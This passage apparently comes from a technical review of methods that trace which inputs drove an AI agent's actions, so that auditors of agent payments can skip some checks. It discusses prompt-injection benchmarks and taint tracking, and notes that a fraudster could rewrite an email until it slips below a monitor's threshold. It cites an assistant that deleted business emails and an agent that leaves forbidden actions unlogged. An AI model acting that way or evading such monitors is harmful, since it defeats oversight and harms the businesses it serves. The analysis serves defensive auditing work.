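| Parameter provenance | 36.5 | 67.7 |
| Failure propagation | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| Unsafe behaviour | 94.8 | 98.8 |

Checking a payment requires several of these answers at once. Suppose an auditor asks about each of the four values in the Marlow call and about the policy behind it, using the better system for each kind of question. If the answers are independent, the chance of naming all five sources correctly is 0.677⁴ × 0.859, or about 18%.

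Some of the errors would do little harm, though. In 73% of its wrong answers about parameters, the ensemble picked a later mention of the same value. One agent found the ZIP code 77242 in a customer's order history, used it to change the address on one order, and then used it to change the address on the customer's account. The ensemble picked the order change instead of the lookup as the source of the ZIP code. A clerk who verified the ZIP code would catch an error in it whichever source the ensemble picked. Counting all such answers as correct would raise the ensemble's score on parameters from 36.5% to about 83%.

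The delivery note is a harder case, because it supplies none of the four values and is not a policy. At best it would count as one of the steps that carry the policy forward to the payment, and the ensemble and Sonnet 4.6 each recovered the exact set of such steps for only about 30% of questions. An auditor also has to think of the right question, and would have no reason to ask where the dispute stamp came from if the agent's copy of the June invoice had no stamp.

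### Sources in the log and causes in the model

A3Bench defines its labels by the visible history and states that they do not establish what happened inside the model. One result illustrates the difference. For 255 questions, the agent was an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, so A3Bench could compare its gradients with those of other models reading the same logs. Two Granite models ranked the labelled source higher than Qwen3.5-9B did, although they would often have chosen a different action.

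If the labels recorded what the acting model had relied on, its own gradients should have had an advantage. Some models may have noisier gradients, but the result suggests that the benchmark mainly measures how well a model reads the log. As with Sightline, a stand-in can therefore score well without showing which records a closed model relied on.

Readers do not always agree on the source either. At least one of two reviewers flagged 246 of the 1,396 questions (17.6%), always because another source was plausible. The researchers settled on one source for each, which makes scoring simple, but a company would want to check both candidates.

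### One main cause per run

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) also mark a single source, but for the whole action, in Huawei's benchmark *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. They collected 1,351 runs in which an agent did what the user had asked, did something unsafe, or refused. Each run has one *primary* component, which they describe as the root cause. They considered marking several equal causes, but decided that this would blur the difference between the decisive component and those that only pass information along, and would make annotators less consistent.

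They tested two simple methods on 1,349 of the runs. The figures are the percentages in which each method ranked the primary component first.

| What the agent did | Temporal gain (%) | Leave-one-out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The user's task | 62.1 | 37.2 |
| An unsafe action | 34.1 | 54.1 |
| A refusal | 15.4 | 69.7 |
| All runs | 36.9 | 53.7 |

Across the three groups combined, leave-one-out found the primary component in 92% of runs where it came immediately before the action and in 30% of the others. The 92% figure includes 117 trivial runs where the only candidates were the system's standing instructions and the user's request, and both methods scored 100% on these. In the longer runs, later steps often repeat or act on what an earlier step introduced, so deleting the earlier step may change little.

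Even a perfect score on this benchmark would not justify leaving the other inputs unchecked. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent ignores a planted instruction and completes its task, and the user's request is labelled as the primary cause. By the same reasoning, the manager's request would be the primary cause of the Marlow payment. A method could get full marks by identifying that request, which hardly needs checking, and the label would give no information about the vendor record, the delivery note or the policy. An input that is not labelled as the primary cause may still have been necessary, and a different version of it might have stopped the payment.

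For some of the unsafe runs, the labels also mark a chain of contributing steps. An *attack chain* consists of the components through which an attacker's influence spread, such as a series of messages that build a pretext before the harmful request. Such messages resemble the supporting forgeries in the invoice fraud that Microsoft found. Averaged over the 127 runs with an attack chain, the top three components by leave-one-out included only about 23% of the marked steps. For *execution chains*, the steps by which the agent carried out the harm, the top three included 64–90%, depending on where the runs came from. But those steps include the agent's own actions, while a clerk needs to find the messages that misled the agent.

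Qian and colleagues, who proposed temporal gain, evaluated their framework on only eight runs, fewer than in either of the two larger benchmarks. They designed these runs around influential memories and tool results, and used Llama-3.1-70B both to produce and to score them. Eight runs are too few to measure reliability, because a method that missed 31% of sources would still get all eight right about 5% of the time.

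### Following untrusted text to a sensitive call

NeuroTaint, the system that Cai and colleagues built to detect both content flow and control influence, reads an agent's log after the run. It looks for paths from untrusted text to calls that can do harm, such as sending an email or running code:

1. It builds a graph of the tool calls. When the agent saves outside text to memory, NeuroTaint saves the text's label too, so the label is still there when a later session retrieves the text.
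2. At each sensitive call, it uses the graph to collect the outside texts that could have reached the call.
3. It compares each text with the call's arguments. It looks for a unique marker that it had added to the text, for shared sequences of characters, and for similar meaning, first in the whole text and then in smaller pieces.
4. If it finds no match, it describes the run to a language model with one text replaced by neutral text, and asks whether the agent would still have made the call.

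The last step is meant to find control influence, but the language model only predicts what the agent would have done, and nobody reruns the agent to check the prediction. NeuroTaint also replaces the texts one at a time, so, like leave-one-out, it handles duplicated information poorly.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios are designed so that untrusted text influences a sensitive call. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.928. FIDES, the label-based planner of Costa and colleagues, scored 0.522.

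A miss rate of 6.5% would be one of the better results for agents, but the scenarios mostly test whether any flow exists. They don't test whether a method can pick the four records that mattered out of forty similar ones. NeuroTaint also wrongly flagged all 14 control scenarios in which the agent's output only shared a topic with the untrusted text. Business records about one supplier nearly always share a topic, so a company could expect many needless checks.

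The test settings may also have helped NeuroTaint. It normally reports a match in meaning when similarity reaches 0.60, but Cai and colleagues set the threshold at 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If these policies apply to the control scenarios, as the name suggests, NeuroTaint required a closer match in the scenarios where the correct answer was that no information had flowed.

### Whether the comparison with FIDES is fair

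FIDES is designed to block risky calls before they happen, and its labels mean that data *may* depend on a source. TaintBench counts a label as a false alarm unless the source actually influenced the data. Most of the 106 false alarms attributed to FIDES are therefore label creep, which its designers accept in return for a guarantee.

The 92 missed flows are more surprising, because joined labels should include every text that influenced a call. In four of the 20 frameworks, the tested version of FIDES flagged none of the 80 scenarios, including the 40 with real flows. That looks more like a problem in connecting FIDES to those frameworks than a limit of labels. FIDES also missed 25 of the 30 flows that crossed between sessions or agents. Cai and colleagues explain that FIDES's labels disappear when a session ends, whereas NeuroTaint saves its own. Preventive systems can also save labels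 with stored data, as SPA and Flowsh do.

A program that flagged all 400 scenarios would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, well above the 0.522 reported for FIDES. So the comparison supports using NeuroTaint to narrow down flows after the event, but it is poor evidence of how well label tracking avoids misses. On InjecAgent, an older benchmark of planted instructions whose labels record unsafe actions, both systems had an F1 of at least 0.993.

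The TaintBench labels also record what each scenario was designed to do, which can differ from what happened in a run. The main results come from agents using GPT-4.1-mini. When Cai and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 instead, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. They suggest that the stronger model often refused to follow the planted text, so there was no flow to find. With such an agent, the shortfall in recall combines real misses with failed attacks, and the rate of real misses is unknown.

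### Labels that a method can guess

Most of these collections use planted instructions or deliberate errors, because whoever inserts an error knows where it is. However, the insertion can leave traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined three benchmarks for a related task, in which a model names the step or agent that caused a run to fail. They asked whether a method could find the labelled answer without the comparison between steps that a real investigation would require.

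Labelled errors can often be found from the wording of individual steps. One benchmark, Who&When Pro, adds an instruction at one step that makes the agent go wrong. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-counting classifier that scores each step of the agent's reasoning without access to the task or neighbouring steps. It found the labelled error in all 311 runs of a text-game agent and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another agent. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found 59% of the errors in the text-game runs.

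The text-game runs had an even simpler cue. The log contained no reasoning after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with reasoning was correct in 310 of 311 cases. Xu and Gao trained two open models on the labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the accuracy of these two models fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while models not trained on the labels lost at most 9.

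This doesn't prove that the high scores are all artefacts. Xu and Gao acknowledge that the faulty step may state its mistake so plainly that a careful reader could spot it from that step alone. But stale business records rarely show that they are out of date. A vendor record with last year's account number, for example, looks like any other vendor record.

In the second benchmark, AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads only the words of the current turn each found 82 of 163 failures. The classifier found 66% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. The type of task may explain part of the difference, since all the coding failures were inserted and most of the natural ones came from other tasks. Still, a company that had calibrated the classifier on inserted errors would have expected it to miss about a third of errors, when it actually missed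 four-fifths of the natural ones.

In the third benchmark, Aegis, the task is to name the set of agents at fault in a conversation. An F1 score that pools all the names barely distinguished GPT-4.1 (50.0%) from blaming every agent (49.2%). When Xu and Gao required the exact set, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and blaming every agent scored 1.5%.

They did not examine A3Bench, TaintBench or the Huawei runs, but similar cues could exist there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 98.8% of the sources of unsafe behaviour in A3Bench, where the source is often a planted instruction, but only 67.7% of the sources of ordinary parameters. A planted command stands out from the data around it, so a method may find it without working out whether the action depended on it. A classifier that scores each input separately would show how much of the 98.8% comes from such cues.

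### What deployed systems record

*LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Lenovo's security laboratory that runs alongside a working agent. A plug-in for the agent framework OpenClaw records every message, document, tool result and memory, and a separate process then looks for the source of each sentence the agent writes. In each input, this process finds the passage whose words best match the sentence. It then uses an embedding model to compare each passage's meaning with the sentence's, and credits the input with the closest match.

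The display gives each source a percentage. In one captured session, it attributes a sentence 72% to the user's prompt and 28% to the model. The first number is based on similarity and the second is 100% minus the first, so neither is a measured contribution. Hou and colleagues found that the percentages were poorly calibrated for telling which source a sentence came from.

Text matching can trace content that flows from an input into an action, but not an input's influence on which action the agent takes. If the vendor record and the email both contain Marlow's account number, LMLineage credits only the closer match. In tests on answers to ten Chinese web questions, it correctly identified whether a sentence came from the user's prompt, the web or the model's own knowledge for 66–79% of sentences. The answers contained only 63 to 70 sentences for each of three models. Accuracy was 55–63%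 when the questions were joined into sessions of 3 to 40 turns.

LMLineage also uses its results to identify inputs that no longer matter. If no sentence has drawn on a document for two turns, the system can replace the document with a short summary. In ten constructed sessions that changed topic halfway through, it never summarised the wrong document, but it identified only 30% of the outdated ones. LMLineage can identify a document as outdated only after attributing at least one sentence to it. In seven of the sessions, it attributed sentences to the user's question while the agent was discussing the first document, and never attributed any to the document. A company that checked only documents with attributed sentences would have left those seven documents unchecked.

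Hou and colleagues cite an incident that shows what a wrongly dropped input can do. An assistant with access to a mailbox deleted business emails after the software shortened its context and removed an instruction not to delete anything. Context shortening caused this error, but a tracing method could make the same kind of error by classifying an input as dispensable when the action depends on it. After the incident, there was no objective way to establish what had been lost.

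*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026), from Amazon, gives a language model the log of a conversation in which a user corrected the agent or seemed dissatisfied. The model works backwards from the agent's answer to the earliest step that explains the error. It relies heavily on the agent's written reasoning, where a phrase such as "According to the KB" points to an entry in the knowledge base. A second agent then opens the files themselves and proposes a correction.

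On 60 synthetic failures, the first stage identified the right step in 72.7% of cases (95% interval 59% to 85%) and had it among its top three in 85%. The second stage proposed the right kind of change to the right file in 82% of cases. For faults in the knowledge base, the system had to decide whether an entry was missing or out of date. It was right 83% of the time when it could read the files and 33% when it could not.

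The researchers wrote the faults into the source files and generated the logs from them, so the test can't measure how often a real agent cites a source in its reasoning that it did not use. Zhao and colleagues developed TRACE on a company's working agent but could not publish that data. TRACE also depends on somebody noticing a problem. If the agent pays the wrong account and the supplier doesn't complain for a month, the log contains no sign of dissatisfaction for TRACE to find.

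Most of the measurements from live use are of speed. On a working OpenClaw server without a graphics processor, LMLineage took a median of 8.7 seconds per job, and 168 seconds for a reply of 70 sentences with 41 documents in the context. Neither Hou and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues measured how often their systems missed an input that affected a deployed agent's action, and nor did any of the benchmark studies. To measure this, a company would have to take a random sample of real payments, verify every record behind them, including those the method had excluded, and rerun the agent with any errors corrected.

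## How much checking could be skipped, and at what risk

Even without measurements from live use, a company can calibrate a tracing method on its past payments once people have labelled them. Xu and colleagues prove how much the company can trust the resulting miss rate.

### Setting the threshold from labelled cases

Suppose reviewers have gone through past payments to 199 suppliers and marked the inputs that each payment used. The company wants to miss at most a fraction α = 1% of used inputs:

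1. For each supplier, pick one payment at random, then pick one of the inputs it used. This gives n = 199 inputs.
2. Score these inputs with the tracing method and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Compute k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Here k = ⌊0.01 × 200⌋ = 2.
4. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold. If the lowest scores are −2.6, −1.9 and −1.2, the threshold is −1.9.
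5. In later payments, check every input that scores −1.9 or more and exclude the rest.

If the Marlow payment's currency table scored −4.8, its two old invoices scored −3.3 and −2.4, and its other seven inputs scored above zero, a clerk would skip the first three and check the rest.

Under the theorem, a used input drawn in the same way from a new supplier has a probability of at most k/(n + 1) of scoring below the threshold, which is 2/200 = 1% here. The threshold is the second-smallest of the 199 old scores, so the new score falls below it only if it is one of the two lowest of all 200. If the new supplier resembles the old ones, the new score is no more likely to be in those two places than any other score.

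Here "resembles" means that the groups are *exchangeable*, so shuffling the old and new suppliers would not change the probabilities of what we observe. Inputs from the same supplier may depend on one another in any way, so step 1 takes only one from each. For example, Marlow's invoices all have the same layout, so a method that misses one will tend to miss the others, and counting each of them would overstate the evidence.

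The procedure needs at least 99 suppliers for α = 1%. With fewer, k is 0 and the company can't exclude anything.

The 1% is an average over possible sets of labelled cases as well as over later payments. A company has only one such set, so its threshold may miss more than 1% of used inputs in the long run. With 199 independent suppliers and k = 2, the chance of this is 41%. To reduce that chance to 10%, the company would need at least 230 suppliers and would have to use the lowest score as its threshold.

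### How much Sightline could exclude

Xu and colleagues used families of code repositories as the groups in their experiments. They calibrated each method at α = 1% on about 1,000 families, measured the share of unused inputs it could exclude in the remaining families, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. They also calibrated on 152 to 155 families from their older collection, which is few enough that k is 1.

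| Unused inputs excluded (%) | Qwen | Granite | Gemma | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline, same collection | 65.6 | 58.5 | 61.6 | 43.9 |
| Best rival, same collection | 29.4 | 22.4 | 37.7 | 26.8 |
| Sightline, older collection | 56.2 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 43.8 |
| Best rival, older collection | 28.6 | 29.9 | 38.4 | 36.1 |

On the same collection, every method missed about 1% of used inputs, as the theorem guarantees for any score. The competing methods exclude fewer inputs because a few used inputs with very low scores lower their thresholds. GIF, for example, gives scores near zero to inputs that produced confident outputs. If those make up more than 1% of used inputs, the threshold must also be near zero, and only inputs that score even lower can go unchecked. GIF excluded between 0.6% and 12.1% of unused inputs on this collection.

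Xu and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold, chosen so that the risk of an unlucky calibration set was at most 10%. With this threshold, Sightline excluded 33.7–58.0% of unused inputs.

Only 12–14% of the inputs in these programs were unused, which limits the saving. Where 12% were unused, excluding 43.9% of those saves about 5% of all checks, and where 14% were unused, excluding 65.6% of those saves about 9%.

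Suppose 130 of 1,000 inputs are unused and the method excludes 60% of them, or 78. If it also wrongly excludes 1% of the 870 used inputs, that adds about nine, for a total of 87. At $6 a check, the company saves about $520 of the $6,000 cost of checking every input, but about one in ten of the inputs it skips was used. If each of those nine supports a payment of $8,400, the expected loss exceeds the saving once a used input has more than about a 1 in 140 chance of containing an error that causes a wrong payment.

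### Agents that read more than they use

An agent that searches for its own documents may read more material that it never uses. Xu and colleagues tested Sightline on one such agent, running Qwen3-8B under attack in AgentDojo. They used 120 of its tool calls, comprising 517 input-call pairs, and calibrated at α = 5%. Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep (labels from inputs that the call had not used), with a miss rate of 3.9%. AttnTrace removed 38.3%, and no other method removed more than 15.7%.

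Xu and colleagues do not report how many of the 517 pairs were unused, so we do not know what share of checks Sightline would have saved. If u is the unused share and we treat 3.9% as the miss rate per input, Sightline excludes 0.5u + 0.039(1 − u) of all inputs.

| Unused share of inputs | Checks skipped | Share of skipped inputs that were used |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 10% | 34% |
| 36% | 20% | 12% |
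| 90% | 45% | 1% |

The last row is for a payment that uses four of forty records. When most inputs are irrelevant, the method skips more checks, and a smaller share of the inputs it skips were used.

The 36% comes from *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to make agents cheaper to run. On programming, command-line and document-search tasks, its agents never used 36% of tool outputs, and they used only 27% of all tokens in tool outputs. Agents often open a whole file to find a few lines, so a clerk who verified only the lines an agent had used could skip more checking than one who verified whole documents.

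However, Park and colleagues count a line as used only if the agent later refers to a value in it, such as a number or a file path. This leaves out most control influence. If a delivery log contains the line "all items received" and the agent pays because of it without mentioning it, the line counts as unused. The true unused share could well be below 36%.

They also had GPT-6 Luna, a small model from OpenAI, label which earlier steps each step depended on. From those labels they calculated that giving each subtask only the history it needed would cut input tokens by 8% in short runs and by 33% in runs with more than 100,000 tokens of context. Longer runs contain more separable work, so each subtask may need a smaller share of the history. But no study has measured Sightline's calibrated miss rate on an agent that reads forty similar business records, which are harder to tell apart.

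### How misses add up

A 1% miss rate applies to each used input separately. If a decision uses four inputs and the misses are independent, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. With forty inputs, it is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

Misses may not be independent, and the calibration theorem does not determine how they cluster within one decision. Across forty inputs, the chance of at least one miss stays at 1% if misses always occur together, but rises to 40% if they never do. Limiting that chance to 1% even in the worst case would require lowering α to 0.025% for each input, which needs at least 3,999 labelled groups.

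An easier remedy is for the company to calibrate on the used input with the lowest score in each labelled payment, rather than one drawn at random. By the same proof, this limits the chance that a new payment has any used input below the threshold. It still needs only 99 groups for α = 1%. The threshold will be lower, though, so the company will exclude fewer inputs and may end up excluding almost none.

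### Rare payments and records that somebody has chosen

A low average miss rate can also hide a high rate among the inputs where misses cost the most. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 used inputs belong to payments above $100,000. At a 1% average miss rate, ten of the 1,000 are missed, and all ten could be among those 20.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) proves that a limit on the average error rate across tool-call arguments can allow a higher rate for one kind of argument. An error here means that planted text changes an argument against the user's wishes and the software lets it through. If one kind makes up a fraction p of all arguments, an average limit of α allows an error rate of up to α/p for that kind. In the paper's data, *target* arguments, such as recipients and payment accounts, make up about 12% of the total, so a 1% average limit could allow errors in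 about 8% of them. On the InjecAgent benchmark, a method with a 10% average limit let through every attacked target argument, although its overall error rate was only 2.9%.

Rahman and colleagues calibrate each kind of argument separately. A company could likewise set one threshold for inputs to small payments and another for inputs to large ones, but only if it has enough labelled cases of each. The researchers had 145 to 531 target arguments for calibration, enough to support a 1% limit on the miss rate. They had at most 22 credentials, such as passwords, and the lowest limit they could support for these averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. A company with 30 labelled large payments can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/31, or about 3%, so it makes more sense to check every input to large payments.

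The miss rate can also vary with the confidence of the output. When Xu and colleagues calibrated Sightline to miss 5% of used inputs overall on Qwen3-8B, it missed 10.1% of those behind the most confident fifth of outputs. When they calibrated each fifth separately with a 1% target, it missed less than 1% of used inputs in every fifth and still excluded 42.5–61.0% of unused inputs.

Separate thresholds don't guarantee protection against an attacker, because a fraudster's email need not resemble any past email. Sightline can score a closed model's calls by running an open model. A fraudster who knows which open model the company uses could run it too, and rewrite the email until it scores below the threshold but still changes the payment. The 1% guarantee would then fail, because it requires new cases to resemble old ones. Rahman and colleagues claim it only if that condition holds or they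 have recalibrated for the new cases.

In the AgentDojo test, Xu and colleagues also used Sightline's labels to block consequential calls labelled untrusted, and none of the 34 attack calls got through. That is encouraging, but nobody had designed those attacks to evade Sightline. Even for attacks of the same kind, blocking all 34 is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have repeatedly defeated defences that rely on a model's own behaviour, without much extra effort.

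### Records that never reached the context

These miss rates cover only inputs the agent read. Suppose the accounts department emailed a notice to hold Marlow's payments, but the agent's mailbox search returned only the top five results and the notice ranked sixth. The notice was never in the context, so no method gives it a score, and a clerk who checked all ten inputs would not see it either.

The ranking can also depend on records that look irrelevant. A planted email that repeats the words "Marlow" and "payment" might take fifth place and push the notice down to sixth. If the agent ignores the email, replaying the payment decision without the email changes nothing. But if the email had never been in the mailbox, the search would have returned the notice and the agent would have stopped. To find this dependence, a tester has to delete the email from the mailbox and repeat the search. A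 label that covered this dependence would have to list every email the search engine compared, because any of them could have changed the ranking.

In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow *AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's (PCAOB) standard on sampling. It warns that an auditor who samples recorded items cannot detect omitted ones, and has to sample from a source that would include them. For example, to look for purchases missing from a company's list of debts, an auditor can start from the payments the company made afterwards. For the payments agent, an auditor could start from the accounts department's own list of disputes and look for payments to the suppliers on it.

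An omission can be detected only by checking against a list of what should be there. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) applies this idea to experiments on agents. Zhu and Chang signed a list of 30 simulated sales before the sales began. Their software confirmed that the set was complete when every record was present, and reported that coverage was inconclusive when they withheld one final record.

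A company could do something similar for each payment by setting a list of required lookups, such as the vendor record, the hold list and open disputes. Ordinary software, not the agent, would run the lookups and block the payment if one was missing. An answer such as "no holds on Marlow at 14:02" then becomes an input that a clerk can verify. The lookups wouldn't catch a dispute that nobody recorded. Zhu and Chang say no system of records can detect that kind of error.

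### How programmers skip work safely

*Program slicing* finds the statements in a program that can affect a chosen variable at a chosen point. A *static* slice contains every statement that may affect the variable for any possible input, while a *dynamic* slice contains only those that affected it in a particular run.

Suppose a payment program sets the amount to $8,400, sets a fee to $50, and adds the fee to the amount if the payment is marked urgent. The static slice for the amount contains all of these steps, so it can support the claim that changing anything outside the slice would leave the amount the same. If the payment is not urgent, a simple dynamic slice contains only the first step. It omits the urgency test because the addition never ran, even though marking the payment urgent would have changed the amount. Sightline's labels miss the absent dispute stamp in the same way.

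After somebody changes a program, *regression test selection* picks the tests that the change could affect, so that programmers can skip the rest. The selection is called *safe* if it never skips an affected test. *Names Are All You Need* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2026) presents a test selection tool for Python. It is often hard to tell which of several functions named "pay" a piece of Python code will call, so the tool first assumes that the code could call any of them. It then uses records of earlier runs to rule out some of these possible calls, which makes the selection slightly less safe.

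The tool skipped 69.9% of test files across 500 code changes in ten projects, and it selected every affected test for 99.6% of the changes. A more cautious tool that tracked dependencies between whole files skipped only about 7%. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which only 7.8–17.4% of tests were relevant to a typical change. By contrast, the programs that Xu and colleagues examined used most of their inputs, so there is far more to skip in testing, regardless of how good the methods are.

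Test selection also has program code to analyse. According to *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026), the usual techniques don't apply directly when the change is a retrained model, because the change in behaviour doesn't appear in any dependency graph. An agent's choice of action has the same problem because it happens inside a model.

Some companies select tests by a learned score instead, which is closer to excluding inputs by score. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Russian technology company T-Technologies that runs only 15% of tests and detects more than 95% of failures. Missing the rest can be acceptable in testing because programmers can run the full set of tests before a release, but a company can't take back a payment so easily.

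### Sampling the excluded inputs

Auditors rarely check everything. The PCAOB allows them to accept some uncertainty when the cost of examining all the data outweighs the harm a wrong conclusion could do. But they must individually examine any item for which that uncertainty is not justified, such as one large enough to distort the accounts by itself. They can divide the rest into groups of similar items and sample from each group, provided every item has a chance of selection.

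A company can treat excluded inputs the same way. Suppose it draws n of them at random, verifies each one and finds no fault. If a fraction p of all excluded inputs were faulty, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, that chance first falls below 5% at 299 checks. So after 299 checks without a fault, the company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the excluded inputs are faulty. If it finds one fault, it needs 473 checks in total to support the same statement.

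Checking only a sample of the excluded inputs saves money only at a large scale. An agent that makes 1,000 payments a month and reads 40 records for each has 40,000 inputs. If a method excludes 8% of them, checking those 3,200 inputs would cost $19,200. Checking a sample of 299 costs $1,794, so the company saves about $17,400. If a smaller company's agent reads 1,000 inputs and the method excludes 87, there are fewer excluded inputs than the sample requires.

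A record is *faulty* if its content is wrong and *influential* if its content could change the action. A currency table with the wrong rate for the yen is faulty, but the error doesn't affect a payment in dollars. The delivery note is influential but may well be correct. The company loses money when a record is wrong and the agent would have acted differently on the correct version. Audit standards similarly distinguish a failure to follow a control from an error in the accounts. The PCAOB gives the example of a payment that shows no sign of approval but was properly authorised, and it expects errors to be less frequent than such lapses.

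Testers can use the sample to measure directly how often a record is both faulty and able to change what the agent does. Whenever a clerk finds a faulty record, a tester corrects it and reruns the agent, with a placebo for comparison. If the agent acts differently, the fault was harmful. Only faulty records need reruns, so this takes far less work than testing every excluded input for influence. It also catches errors that the labels don't capture, such as a dispute stamp missing from an old invoice, because the tester reruns the agent with the correct content.

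But 1% is a weak limit for payments. Among 3,200 excluded inputs, it allows up to 32 harmful faults a month, which could cost $268,800 if each led to a wrong payment of $8,400. At $6 a check, skipping checks saves money only if fewer than 1 in 1,400 excluded inputs contain a harmful fault. To show that with 95% confidence, the company would have to check 4,193 random excluded inputs and find no harmful faults. The agent excludes fewer inputs than that in a month, so the company would have to pool checks from several months in which neither the agent nor its records changed much.

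Random sampling is also a poor way to find fraud. If a single forged email is among the 3,200 excluded inputs, a sample of 299 has about a 9% chance of including it.

### Uses that the evidence supports

The safest use of a score is to decide which inputs to check first. If a clerk will verify all ten inputs, giving a low score to one that mattered only delays its check. If the clerk has time for only four, starting with the highest scores is better than picking at random. In the AgentDojo test, Sightline scored a used input higher than an unused one about 85% of the time. That is good enough for ordering, but the company should still treat any inputs the clerk didn't reach as unchecked.

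Never checking an input is easiest to justify when the system's design keeps it out of the decision. In the Marlow example, the software could keep the email, the two old invoices and the currency table out of the conversation that determines the payment. The company would then skip four checks out of ten and save $24. If the labels are right and the design leaves no gaps, skipping these checks adds no risk of a miss that would build up over forty records. But the agent also can't respond to anything in the excluded records, so the required lookups have to cover holds and disputes.

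Excluding inputs by score is harder to justify, because both the saving and the guarantee are modest. The case for it is strongest when the actions are small and reversible, the volume is high, and the errors to be found are ordinary ones such as typing mistakes and stale copies. A company that wanted to try it could proceed as follows:

1. Verify every input to a large or irreversible action, and verify any payee or account number regardless of its score.
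2. Calibrate a threshold for the remaining actions, using the lowest-scoring used input in each labelled case.
3. Treat copies of a fact as one group, and exclude the group only if every copy is below the threshold.
4. Draw a random sample of the excluded inputs, verify them, and rerun the agent with any fault corrected.
5. Stop excluding inputs if the sample no longer supports the chosen limit, and recalibrate when the model, the tools or the sources of records change.

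Grouping copies in step 3 can only add checks, so it doesn't weaken the guarantee from step 2. Step 4 keeps the company from relying on labels alone and shows whether an old threshold has stopped working.

### What an auditable claim has to specify

A statement such as "the records our agent ignored don't need checking" is too vague to test. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose that a claim about an agent is auditable only if it fixes four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The verdict can then be that the records support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable.

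For the payments agent, an auditable claim might be that fewer than 1% of excluded inputs were faulty:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Exclusion rule 4: skip inputs that score below −1.9, except any that supply a payee or account number |
| Actions and period | Payments under $10,000 made by version 7 of the agent in March |
| Records and writers | List of all inputs, from the software that delivers them; payments, from the bank; results of the checks, from the clerks |
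| Decision rule | 299 random checks: no faults supports the claim, seven or more contradict it, and one to six leave it undecidable |

The decision rule uses a 5% error rate in both directions. If exactly 1% of excluded inputs were faulty, a sample of 299 would contain no faulty inputs about 5% of the time and seven or more about 3% of the time.

Yue Zhao and colleagues set sampling aside and deal mainly with claims that *every* action met a policy. A sample can never support such a claim, though one clear exception contradicts it. So a company that relies on sampling has to claim a rate and state its confidence level. If it makes an invariance claim instead, it also has to state the range of contents covered.

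The records need more than one writer. Yue Zhao and colleagues prove that if the agent and the team that runs it write all the records, no sound rule can establish that every action complied. Their proof compares two histories that leave the same log. In one, every action complied, while in the other the agent also took a forbidden action and didn't record it. Any rule that reads only the log must give both the same verdict. Signing the log doesn't help, because a signature protects only the entries that exist. They also cite an experiment in which a chain of cryptographic checks over an agent system's own log detected none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the system revealed all 28.

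For excluded inputs, the outside record could be logs from the mail server and the databases of every document they send to the agent. An auditor can compare those logs with the agent's list to find inputs the list leaves out, and can draw the random sample from the complete set. The company should commit to its threshold, its labelled cases and its sampling method before the month begins, much as Zhu and Chang signed their list of sales in advance. Otherwise it could try several thresholds or samples and report only a result that showed no faults.
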